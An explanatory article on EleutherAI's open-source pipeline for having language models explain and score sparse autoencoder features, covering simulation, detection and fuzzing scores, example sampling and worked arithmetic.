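# EleutherAI's Automated Pipeline for Explaining and Scoring Sparse Autoencoder Features

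## Why sparse features need automatic labels, and how labels were first scored

Automated interpretability means using language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to, and to check those descriptions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source pipeline for this in July 2024, first called sae-auto-interp and later delphi. The pipeline works on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an extra network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many parts called features. One language model writes a short explanation of each feature, and a second tests the explanation on other text.

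### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The most obvious unit to interpret is the neuron, which produces one of these numbers per token and "fires" on the tokens where that number is high. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons across 48 layers.

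Many neurons in language models fire for more than one reason. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by using a direction (a particular mixture of neurons) for each property instead of a separate neuron. These directions overlap and interfere, but this does little harm as long as few of the properties occur at the same time.

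Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found them even in models trained so that superposition could not occur. In their toy example, a model has one on-off neuron to represent four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token for A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and therefore the polysemantic neuron. This is a reason to leave the language model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

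An SAE does the taking apart. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list *c* of feature activations, usually much longer than *x* and nearly all zeros. Its decoder then adds up the features' directions, weighted by *c*, to rebuild *x*. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write this as

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

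where the rows of *M* are the feature directions *f*ᵢ, *b* is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (Bricken and colleagues use separate weights for the encoder and the decoder.) Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant α, and it pushes most of them to zero.

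For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart at *f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), and the bias is zero. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, then *x* = (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of *x* with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2*f*₁ = (2, 0), which is exactly *x*. The list (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild *x*, since the three directions sum to zero, but its penalty is 5α, compared with 2α for the sparse list.

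If feature 2 is present at strength 2 instead, then *x* = (−1, 1.73) and the hidden layer is (0, 2, 0), which is again exact. The first neuron is −1, as it would be for feature 3 at the same strength, so that neuron alone can't distinguish the two features. But when features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 2, *x* = (1, 1.73) and the hidden layer is (1, 1, 0), so the reconstruction is half the right size.

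Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, using 8 billion recorded activation vectors. Many SAE features are easy to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues found one in Pythia-70M, a small open model, that fires on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the probability the model gives to "s" coming next. SAEs also lose some information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of one Pythia-70M layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

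### More features than people can read

For each feature, an SAE provides a direction and a record of the tokens on which the feature fires, but no label. Someone has to read those tokens and work out what they have in common. *DECODE* (2026) says that SAEs typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features and calls manual inspection at that scale infeasible.

Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, budgeted about 2.20 dollars for three crowd workers to judge one existing explanation of one neuron. At that rate, checking one explanation for each of the 262,144 features in a single SAE on one layer would cost around 577,000 dollars, not including the cost of writing the explanations. The set of GPT-2 SAEs for which EleutherAI estimated costs has 1.5 million features. When EleutherAI compared human and machine explanations, one of the researchers labelled 35 features by hand, while each language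 model labelled 350.

Labeling also has to be repeated, because every new SAE has a new set of features, and Cunningham and colleagues could train one of their small SAEs in under an hour on a single graphics card.

### Explaining a neuron, then simulating it

EleutherAI set out to reduce the cost of a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons a year before its pipeline. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain every neuron in the MLP layers (which process each token position separately) of GPT-2 XL. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, and William Saunders devised the scoring.

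*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) describes the OpenAI team's procedure. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. For a given neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single activations and showed them to GPT-4 with the activation beside each token. GPT-4 replied with a short description. In the second step, called simulation, a fresh copy of GPT-4 received only the description and some unseen text, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. A good description should let a reader with no other information about the neuron predict where it fires.

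The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the true activations *a*, over all *n* tokens of the scoring text:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The bars denote means. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, 0 means there is no linear relation, and a negative score means they tend to move in opposite directions. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts half the true value everywhere still scores 1.

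Take a feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't", a case that EleutherAI uses in its blog post. Suppose the explanation just reads "the word 'stop'", and treat each word as one token:

| Token | Don't | stop | before | the | next | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The true values average 1.67 and the predicted ones 3.33. The first "stop" contributes 6.67 × 8.33 = 55.6 to the numerator, the second contributes 6.67 × (−1.67) = −11.1, and each of the other four tokens contributes (−3.33) × (−1.67) = 5.6, for a total of 66.7. The two sums of squares in the denominator are 133.3 and 83.3, so *r* = 66.7 / √(133.3 × 83.3) = 0.63. The explanation is too broad but still gets a respectable score. It would get a perfect score on "Don't stop the music", because that sentence contains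 no "stop" on which the feature is inactive.

The score therefore depends heavily on which text the simulator is given. When Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features, they had GPT-3.5 simulate each feature on ten 64-token fragments, five from among those where the feature fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Purely random text would be a fairer test if there were enough of it, but 640 tokens is too few. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would be absent from 640 random tokens about 94% of the time, and if every true activation is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. Including the strong fragments ensures that there are activations to predict, while the random ones add weaker activations, which an explanation written from the strongest examples may well not fit.

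Activations are large in the strong fragments and mostly small in the random ones, so a simulator can get part of its correlation by telling the two kinds of fragment apart. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by scoring on random fragments alone. The scores fell considerably, though SAE features still scored higher than the other ways of choosing directions that they had tried, most clearly in the early layers. Even the random fragments had to show some variation in the feature's activation. The test therefore excluded text on which the feature was inactive throughout, which is where one would look for the stray "stop".

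The results for neurons were modest. OpenAI's summary of its work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports over 1,000 neurons (roughly one in 300) with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but says the vast majority of explanations score poorly. Lee and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 as the simulator, found an average score of 0.12 for GPT-4's explanations of randomly chosen neurons. SAE features scored higher on average, but not in every case. The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

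A high score also didn't guarantee an accurate explanation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether neurons fire on all and only the text that OpenAI's explanations describe, and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. OpenAI pointed out that its method relates a neuron only to the input text and ignores the neuron's effects later in the model. It also called the procedure compute-intensive. EleutherAI later estimated that applying earlier methods to 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about 200,000 dollars.

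### The measures behind the newer scores

Much of EleutherAI's alternative relies on treating an explanation as a classifier, a rule that sorts text into examples that activate the feature and examples that do not. The method counts the mistakes a scorer makes when applying this rule. Recall is the share of activating examples that the scorer accepts. Precision is the share of accepted examples that activate the feature. For the feature above, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision, but its recall is low because it misses every "won't stop". EleutherAI argues that simulation scoring is biased toward recall, and the worked example supports this.

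Suppose a test has 50 activating and 20 non-activating examples, as in EleutherAI's first experiments, and the scorer accepts 40 of the activating examples and 5 of the non-activating ones. Recall is 40/50 = 0.80 and precision is 40/45 = 0.89. Precision depends on the proportion of non-activating examples in the test. With 200 of them and the same error rate, the scorer would wrongly accept 50, and precision would drop to 40/90 = 0.44. Plain accuracy also depends on this proportion, and a scorer that accepts everything would get 50 of the original 70 examples right, or 71%. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the share of activating examples accepted and the share of non-activating examples rejected. In the original test it is (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775, while a scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5, the level of chance.

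Some tests give each example a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, and the usual measure for these is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. If two activating examples get 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-activating ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the activating example has the higher number in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would again score 0.5 on average.

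Correlation can also show how well two scoring methods agree when they grade the same few hundred explanations. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired grades lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the grades' ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two methods order the explanations. If one method gives three explanations 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 1, 2 and 30, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.88.

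### The EleutherAI project

Caden Juang, Gonçalo Paulo, Jacob Drori and Nora Belrose published the blog post that introduced the pipeline, *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features*, at the end of July 2024. Juang wrote most of the code and devised the methods. Paulo ran the explanation and scoring experiments and labelled the 35 features by hand. Drori contributed many of the prompts and early ideas, and Belrose supervised the work and trained the SAEs for Llama 3 8B. The EleutherAI (2024) code repository dates from 18 June of that year and has an Apache licence, which lets anyone reuse the code.

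*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a full paper, followed in October 2024, with Alex Mallen joining Paulo, Juang and Belrose as an author. It appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025 (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces five scoring methods, all of which take less compute than simulation. Its abstract originally linked to sae-auto-interp, and the ICML version links to delphi, so the name changed between the two versions.

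According to the package's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the new name comes from the temple at Delphi and its inscription, "Know Thyself". Development has continued since the paper, and the scripts that reproduce its experiments are now in a separate branch of the code. The package still includes simulation scoring, in a modified copy of OpenAI's program, so users can run the old test and the new ones on the same explanations.

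## From recorded activations to a written explanation

### Recording where each feature fires

The pipeline first runs the subject model over a large body of text and records where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection on which they had also trained their own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They fed the text to the model in 256-token stretches, each beginning with a start-of-text marker. Most of their experiments concern Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with public SAEs for every layer. For this model they discarded the activations on the start marker, because the SAEs had not been trained on that position.

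Sparsity keeps the recording to a manageable size. An SAE with 131,072 features produces 1.3 trillion values over 10 million tokens, but nearly all of them are zero. In the Gemma SAEs of this size, an average of 30 to 66 features fire per token, depending on the layer. The pipeline stores only the non-zero values and their locations. At 50 active features per token, that is 500 million values for a layer, or an average of about 3,800 per feature.

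Many features fire far less often than the average. In an earlier version of delphi's documentation, EleutherAI sets a minimum of 200 examples for a feature to enter the pipeline, and the same settings call for 40 activating examples to write the explanation and another 100 to test it. A feature has to fire on about one token in 50,000 to reach 200 activations in 10 million tokens. Paulo and colleagues counted how many features fall short:

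| Features in the SAE | Text | Context length | Fire fewer than 200 times | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | not reported | 5% |
| 131k | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | not reported |

With the standard settings, around 39,000 of the 131,072 features in one SAE are too rare to explain, and half of those never fire. Lengthening the context from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the length on which the SAEs were trained, makes two thirds of the silent features fire. Nearly all of those features also fire at 256 tokens when the text comes from the Pile (in a version without copyrighted material), which is closer to the SAEs' training data. So most of them seem to be silent because 10 million tokens of RedPajama don't contain enough of the text that activates them,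 rather than because they need a longer context. Paulo and colleagues interpret the smaller loss of features in the 16k SAE similarly, suggesting that the larger SAE has learned more features specific to its training data.

The choice of text matters much less for the features that do fire. Explanations based on the Pile had a median detection score of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for those based on RedPajama.

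### What the explainer receives

The pipeline builds 32-token examples from the stored activations and divides them into one set for writing the explanation and another for testing it, so an explanation is never scored on the examples used to write it. The pipeline cuts the text into examples without regard to where the feature fires. If a feature fires on "stop" after "don't", an example may begin at "stop", in which case it gives the explainer none of the preceding text.

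Where OpenAI's prompt listed the tokens one per line, EleutherAI's keeps the text in one piece. Double angle brackets surround the tokens on which the feature fires, a single pair enclosing a whole run of them, and a list of activation strengths follows each example. The prompt includes worked examples to teach the explainer the format. One of them concerns an imaginary feature for idioms:

| Text | Strength on each marked token |
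|---|---|
| `and he was <<over the moon>> to find` | over 5, the 6, moon 9 |
| `we'll be laughing <<till the cows come home>>! Pro` | till 5, the 5, cows 8, come 8, home 8 |
| `but really there's more <<than meets the eye>>!` | than 5, meets 7, the 6, eye 8 |

The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The real examples, usually 40 of them, follow the worked ones, and the explainer has to write the same kind of answer for them. Under the instructions, it should briefly describe what the examples have in common, ignore uninformative examples, and avoid mentioning the brackets or listing alternative explanations. The explanation goes on the last line after a fixed label so that a program can extract it.

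Some features fire weakly on a large share of tokens, and marking all of those tokens would fill the explainer's examples with brackets. EleutherAI therefore added an option to mark only tokens whose activation exceeds a chosen fraction of the example's strongest activation. In one application, the team set this fraction at 70%. In the first idiom above, the cutoff would then be 6.3, and only "moon" would be marked.

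The resulting explanations vary considerably in how informative they are. Paulo and colleagues took a random sentence from RedPajama and displayed explanations for some of the features active in it. In detection scoring, a scorer identifies which whole examples activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the correct tokens are marked. The explanation for a feature in layer 5 describes feminine third-person pronouns and nouns for women, and it scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. The explanation for a feature in layer 0 covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which rules out very little, and it scored 0.68 and 0.56.

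### Which examples to show

If a feature has 4,000 activating examples, the 40 strongest are the top 1%, and an explainer given only those has no direct information about the other 99%. OpenAI had used the five strongest excerpts for each neuron, while Bricken and colleagues had given their explainer 49 examples from different levels of activation.

EleutherAI first compared ways of choosing examples on GPT-2. The team tried the strongest 10, 20 or 40 examples, random draws from the strongest 200, random draws from all activating examples, and a half-and-half mixture. Explanations written from only the strongest examples did worse than those written from the whole range.

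The later paper repeats the comparison on more than 500 features of the 131k-feature Gemma SAEs. These SAEs read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, served as both explainer and scorer. For every feature the test used 100 non-activating examples and 100 activating ones, ten from each activation decile. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the explainer's examples: taking the strongest, drawing at random, and drawing equally from every decile. The median scores were:

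| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from every decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and decile sampling give almost the same result. This is expected because a random draw of 40 examples includes four from each decile on average and misses any particular decile only about 1.5% of the time.

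Explanations written from decile-sampled examples score slightly higher on fuzzing and detection than those written from the strongest examples. With decile sampling, the middle half of the features scored between 0.69 and 0.87 on fuzzing, so scores vary much more between features than between sampling methods. On embedding scoring, in which a small model ranks examples by their similarity to the explanation, the strongest examples do best.

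The advantage also comes partly from the test, because the explainer's examples and the test examples are both drawn from every decile. EleutherAI attributed the gain to this match in the blog post. Paulo and colleagues add that the gain would disappear if the test used only the strongest activations, and they see this as a weakness of the older practice of relying on strong examples for both explanation and testing. A breakdown by decile supports them. In detection, explanations written from the strongest examples are better at rejecting non-activating text but miss more of the weak activations. Explanations written from wider samples also lose accuracy on weak activations, but they lose less.

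It is less clear whether an explanation should cover weak activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, put activations below the top level at more than 98% of the total and found them much noisier than the strongest. EleutherAI suspected that weak activations often have less to do with the "true" feature, especially in small SAEs. If that is right, an explainer given a broad sample has to account for some noise along with the signal.

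Two features from the paper show how much an explanation can depend on which examples the explainer is given. For one of them, the explainer was given the strongest examples and described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, whether in chemistry, computing or a physical barrier. Given examples from the whole activation range, it wrote a less tidy explanation that covers buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The feature apparently responds to the letters as much as to the idea. The broad explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, and the narrow one scored 0.80 and 0.74.

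The other feature concerns food. When the explainer saw the strongest examples, it described the feature in terms of descriptions of food and events where people eat, with frequent mentions of leftovers. This explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. When it saw examples from the whole range, it produced a vague statement about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than a random one. The weaker examples obscured the pattern that was obvious in the strong ones, and the explainer instead described grammar common to almost any text.

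Decile sampling is therefore a sensible default, but it fails badly for some features. Since both failures show up in the scores, one remedy would be to write an explanation with each sampling method and keep the one that scores higher on a new set of examples. This would require a second explanation and a second test for every feature.

### Number of examples, reasoning and context

The other settings made less difference than one might expect. Paulo and colleagues varied them on the same SAEs, again with Llama 3.1 70B in both roles:

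| Setting | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| With activation strengths | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Without activation strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| With chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

More examples help only up to 40, at least for this explainer. The list of activation strengths adds about 0.01 to the score, so the explainer gets most of the useful information from the brackets.

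With chain of thought, the explainer reasons in writing before it answers. The prompt has it pick out a few of the marked words, note what the examples share, and then form a hypothesis. In the idiom example, the written reasoning is that the marked words belong to common idioms, that exclamation marks follow some of them, and that all three texts are positive in tone. Paulo and colleagues write in an appendix that chain of thought slightly raises the scores, but in their medians the fuzzing score is unchanged and the other two are a little lower. It slows the explainer considerably, and they left it out of their main experiments. EleutherAI had already found in its blog experiments that chain of thought led the explainer to dwell on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations.

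The blog experiments also tested whether explanations improve when the prompt includes the tokens that a feature promotes. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the subject model uses to turn activations into next-token scores gives a number for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest numbers are the ones the feature makes the model more likely to write. Including them didn't significantly improve the scores. But EleutherAI's tests covered only the text on which a feature fires, so an explanation that was right about the feature's effects had little chance of scoring higher for it. The result is also weak evidence about whether promoted tokens help a human reader. Explanations of output features need these tokens most, and testing those explanations requires a different method.

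Changing the length of the examples had no significant effect on the scores, but Paulo and colleagues also write that 32 tokens are too few for the explainer to identify features with complex activation patterns. Both can be true if such features are a minority, because a median over hundreds of features barely changes when a few of them improve. For example, a feature might fire on a person's name only at its second mention, 100 tokens after the first. The subject model had both mentions in its 256-token context, but the explainer receives only the second and will probably describe the feature as firing on names. Paulo and colleagues think 32 tokens are enough for most features, but they expect the features that need longer context to be important and planned to develop better methods for them. Features that depend on more than 256 tokens of context are lost earlier, when the activations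 are recorded.

### How good the explainer has to be

The largest effect in these experiments comes from the explainer itself. Paulo and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a proprietary model from Anthropic, and with a person who explained 100 features by hand. They also ran the older simulation scoring on 100 features. The medians were:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
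|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Increasing the explainer model's size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raises the fuzzing score by 0.06, more than any change to the prompt. Models larger than that seem to bring no further benefit. The July 2024 blog post used the older Llama 3 70B and found open models somewhat behind Claude. With Llama 3.1 there was almost no difference, which matters because the project is meant to let anyone reproduce its explanations with open models.

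The comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, because the team developed the prompt on Llama 3.1 and didn't adjust it. The scorer was also a Llama model, and explanations written by the same model may have been easier for it to apply. Neither point matters much, since Claude still scored within 0.01 of Llama 70B on fuzzing and detection.

The human explainer did no better than the two large models on fuzzing and detection, but on simulation the human explanations scored 0.36, against 0.30 for the best model. Paulo and colleagues describe the large models' explanations as similar to a human's. That fits the fuzzing and detection scores, but the simulation scores suggest that the human explanations contained something that those yes-or-no tests didn't pick up. This is only a hint, because the comparison used 100 features and the paper mentions no second human explainer. EleutherAI had said of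 its first human comparison that people don't write explanations to score well on fuzzing and detection, and that the explanations they find good may call for other measures.

### Features that hardly need an explainer

Some features follow rules so simple that a few lines of code can find them. EleutherAI's blog post proposes two filters that could remove such features before the language model writes explanations.

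One filter looks for features that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. For each position *t* up to GPT-2's full context length *T*, the program works out the share of texts *p*ₜ in which the feature fires there. It then computes the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much the position tells one about whether the feature is active. In the standard form,

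$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{\bar p} + (1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-\bar p}\right]$$

where *p̄* is the average of *p*ₜ over all positions. A feature that fires equally often everywhere gets 0. One that fires on every token in the first half of the context and on none in the second gets ln 2, about 0.69.

EleutherAI found more positional features in early layers than in late ones, but they made up less than 0.1% of the features in every layer. The method comes from earlier work on neurons by Elena Voita and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.05. EleutherAI tried several thresholds. A threshold of 0.05 suits neurons, many of which fire often, better than it suits SAE features. The mutual information between a feature's firing and token position can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the feature fires, which is only about 0.008 for a feature that fires on 0.1% of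 tokens. A threshold of 0.05 would miss such a feature even if it fired at one exact position in every text and nowhere else. Positional features may therefore be somewhat more common than EleutherAI's count suggests.

The other filter looks for features that fire on particular tokens regardless of context. It starts with features whose top 80% of activations fall on at most 20 different tokens. For each of those tokens, the program builds two sequences, each containing the token and 19 others drawn at random from the vocabulary, and runs them through the model and the SAE. If the feature still fires in more than, say, 90% of the sequences, the surrounding text evidently doesn't matter. The feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" would meet the first condition, since it fires on a single word, but fail the second, because "don't" or "won't" would almost never come before "stop"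 in a random sequence.

EleutherAI sampled 1,000 features from every other layer of GPT-2 and found that a substantial share of those in the early layers fire on particular tokens regardless of context. A list of those tokens fully explains such a feature, and is likely to be more exact than an explanation written by a language model. EleutherAI also searched for features that fire after a small set of preceding tokens, as the "stop" feature does, and found only a handful.

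### What delphi does now

The current package largely follows the 2024 pipeline. EleutherAI still recommends recording at least 10 million tokens, its example still uses 256-token stretches, and the default explainer is a compressed Llama 3.1 70B. The default text has changed from RedPajama-v2 to a sample named after SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model. For a new SAE, text close to its training data would be a better choice than this default, because many features stopped activating when Paulo and colleagues used text unlike the SAEs' training data.

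The more important addition is a contrastive explainer. In the original prompt, the feature fires on every example. Without similar text that leaves the feature inactive, the explainer can easily describe something broader than the feature. The contrastive version adds such text to the prompt. An embedding model turns activating and non-activating examples into vectors, and a similarity search selects the non-activating examples closest in meaning to the activating ones. The documented settings allow up to 15 activating and 5 non-activating examples. For the "stop" feature, a sentence about the next stop on a bus route, placed beside "don't stop", would show the explainer that the word alone doesn't activate the feature.

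EleutherAI's documentation gives no scores for the contrastive explainer, which the package uses only when the user asks for non-activating examples selected by similarity. The contrastive explainer also uses fewer activating examples than the 40 that worked best in the paper, so any gain in precision may come with some loss of coverage. Adding non-activating examples doesn't help with features whose meaning lies in their effect on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne note that delphi doesn't examine the tokens a feature promotes, which EleutherAI had tried adding to the prompt in 2024.

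## Detection and fuzzing: treating an explanation as a yes-or-no test

In simulation scoring, a model predicts how strongly a feature fires on every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this work is unnecessary, because the main thing to know about a sparse feature is whether it fires at all. Detection and fuzzing therefore test an explanation only as a yes-or-no classifier.

### When a yes-or-no answer is enough

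A feature is zero on nearly every token. Paulo and colleagues reason that a predictor could capture most of the variance in a feature's activations by giving the feature's average non-zero strength wherever it expects the feature to fire, and zero everywhere else. They add that simulation concentrates on activating text, which they put at less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each feature, and that distinguishing activating from non-activating text seems more important.

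They make the argument in words, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the feature fires on a fraction *p* of tokens, and that its non-zero activations have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Over all tokens the mean activation is *pm* and the mean square is *p*(*m*² + *s*²), so the variance is

$$p(m^2+s^2) - p^2m^2 = p(1-p)m^2 + ps^2$$

A perfect yes-or-no predictor outputs *m* on every active token and 0 on all the others. It makes errors only on the active tokens, and their mean square over all tokens is *ps*². The remainder is what it captures, as a share of the total:

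$$\frac{(1-p)m^2}{(1-p)m^2+s^2}$$

For a rare feature, 1 − *p* is almost exactly 1, so the share depends almost entirely on the ratio of *s* to *m*. The square root of the share is the correlation between the predictor and the true activations, so it is also the simulation score the predictor would get on ordinary text.

| Spread of non-zero activations | Share of variance captured | Correlation |
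|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.25*m* | 94% | 0.97 |
| *s* = 0.5*m* | 80% | 0.89 |
| *s* = *m* | 50% | 0.71 |
| *s* = 2*m* | 20% | 0.45 |

The argument depends on a feature firing at roughly the same strength each time. Sparsity, the reason Paulo and colleagues give, has little effect on the result. With *s* = 0.5*m*, a feature that fires on one token in 100 gets 79.8%, and one that fires on one token in 10,000 gets 80.0%.

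Suppose a feature fires on four of 1,000 tokens, with strengths 1, 1, 3 and 3. The mean strength on those four tokens is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Predicting 2 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere leaves a squared error of 4 out of a total of about 20, so the predictor captures 80% of the variance. If the feature instead fires on five tokens, with strengths 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is also 2. The same prediction then leaves an error of 20 out of about 40, so it captures only half the variance. The token with strength 6 contributes 36 of that 40, but a yes-or-no test would count it as one of five active examples.

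In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) derives the same relation for a predictor that picks the middle token of every example, when the feature fires only on that token. A predictor can therefore achieve a high correlation using only the positions of the active tokens, regardless of their meaning.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also raises a more basic objection to ignoring activation strength. It argues that showing that a feature is active if and only if a concept is present isn't enough to understand the feature. One must also explain why the feature was as active as it was, or claim that the strength doesn't matter. The paper's examples come from a different kind of model, whose own units are unusually easy to interpret, but they show what a yes-or-no answer would lose. One unit in a bracket-counting circuit has three activation levels,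 for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The activations of other units grow steadily through the text, which lets the model pay more attention to recent tokens.

Detection and fuzzing ignore how strongly a feature fires. In EleutherAI's *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) removed differences in strength by forcing every feature activation to be 0 or 1. They did this mainly in transcoders, networks built like SAEs that predict a model component's output from its input. The binary features matched or beat ordinary ones on average fuzzing score, though the networks reconstructed their targets less well. The binary features often did worse than ordinary ones when scores were weighted by how often each feature fires. Some binary features fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, while no ordinary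 feature in the same layer fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information usually held in weak activations had moved into these features. If so, how strongly an ordinary feature fires carries information that a yes-or-no test leaves out.

### Too broad and too narrow

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied the yes-or-no standard to OpenAI's neuron explanations before EleutherAI built its pipeline. It is difficult to decide which text an explanation covers, and the paper remarks that explanations "often need their own explanations". In EleutherAI's tests, the scorer makes that decision.

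An explanation can fail this standard by covering too much or too little. EleutherAI's example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), where the phrases are "don't stop" and "can't stop". That paper uses the example to criticise simulation for rewarding broad explanations, and predicts that such failures will become more severe as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. It also says that measuring precision by simulation with GPT-4 is extremely expensive, so a cheaper test could help.

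A cheaper test doesn't fill it automatically. Suppose a test has 100 activating examples, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 non-activating examples drawn at random. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, then 100 random examples of 32 tokens contain it about 0.3 times on average, so assume that none of them does. A scorer that applies each explanation without error would produce these results:

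| Explanation | Activating accepted | Non-activating rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 0.80 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The test catches the narrow explanation, but it can't distinguish the broad one from the correct one. If all 100 non-activating examples contained "stop" in other phrases, the broad explanation would drop to 0.50 and the other two would keep their scores.

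The broad explanation predicts the feature's activations poorly in ordinary text. For a rare feature, the share of variance that an imperfect yes-or-no predictor captures is roughly the share a perfect one would capture times precision times recall, as long as the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to activation strength. If only one "stop" in 20 follows "don't" or "won't", the broad explanation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. If a perfect predictor would capture 80% of the variance, the broad explanation would capture about 4%.

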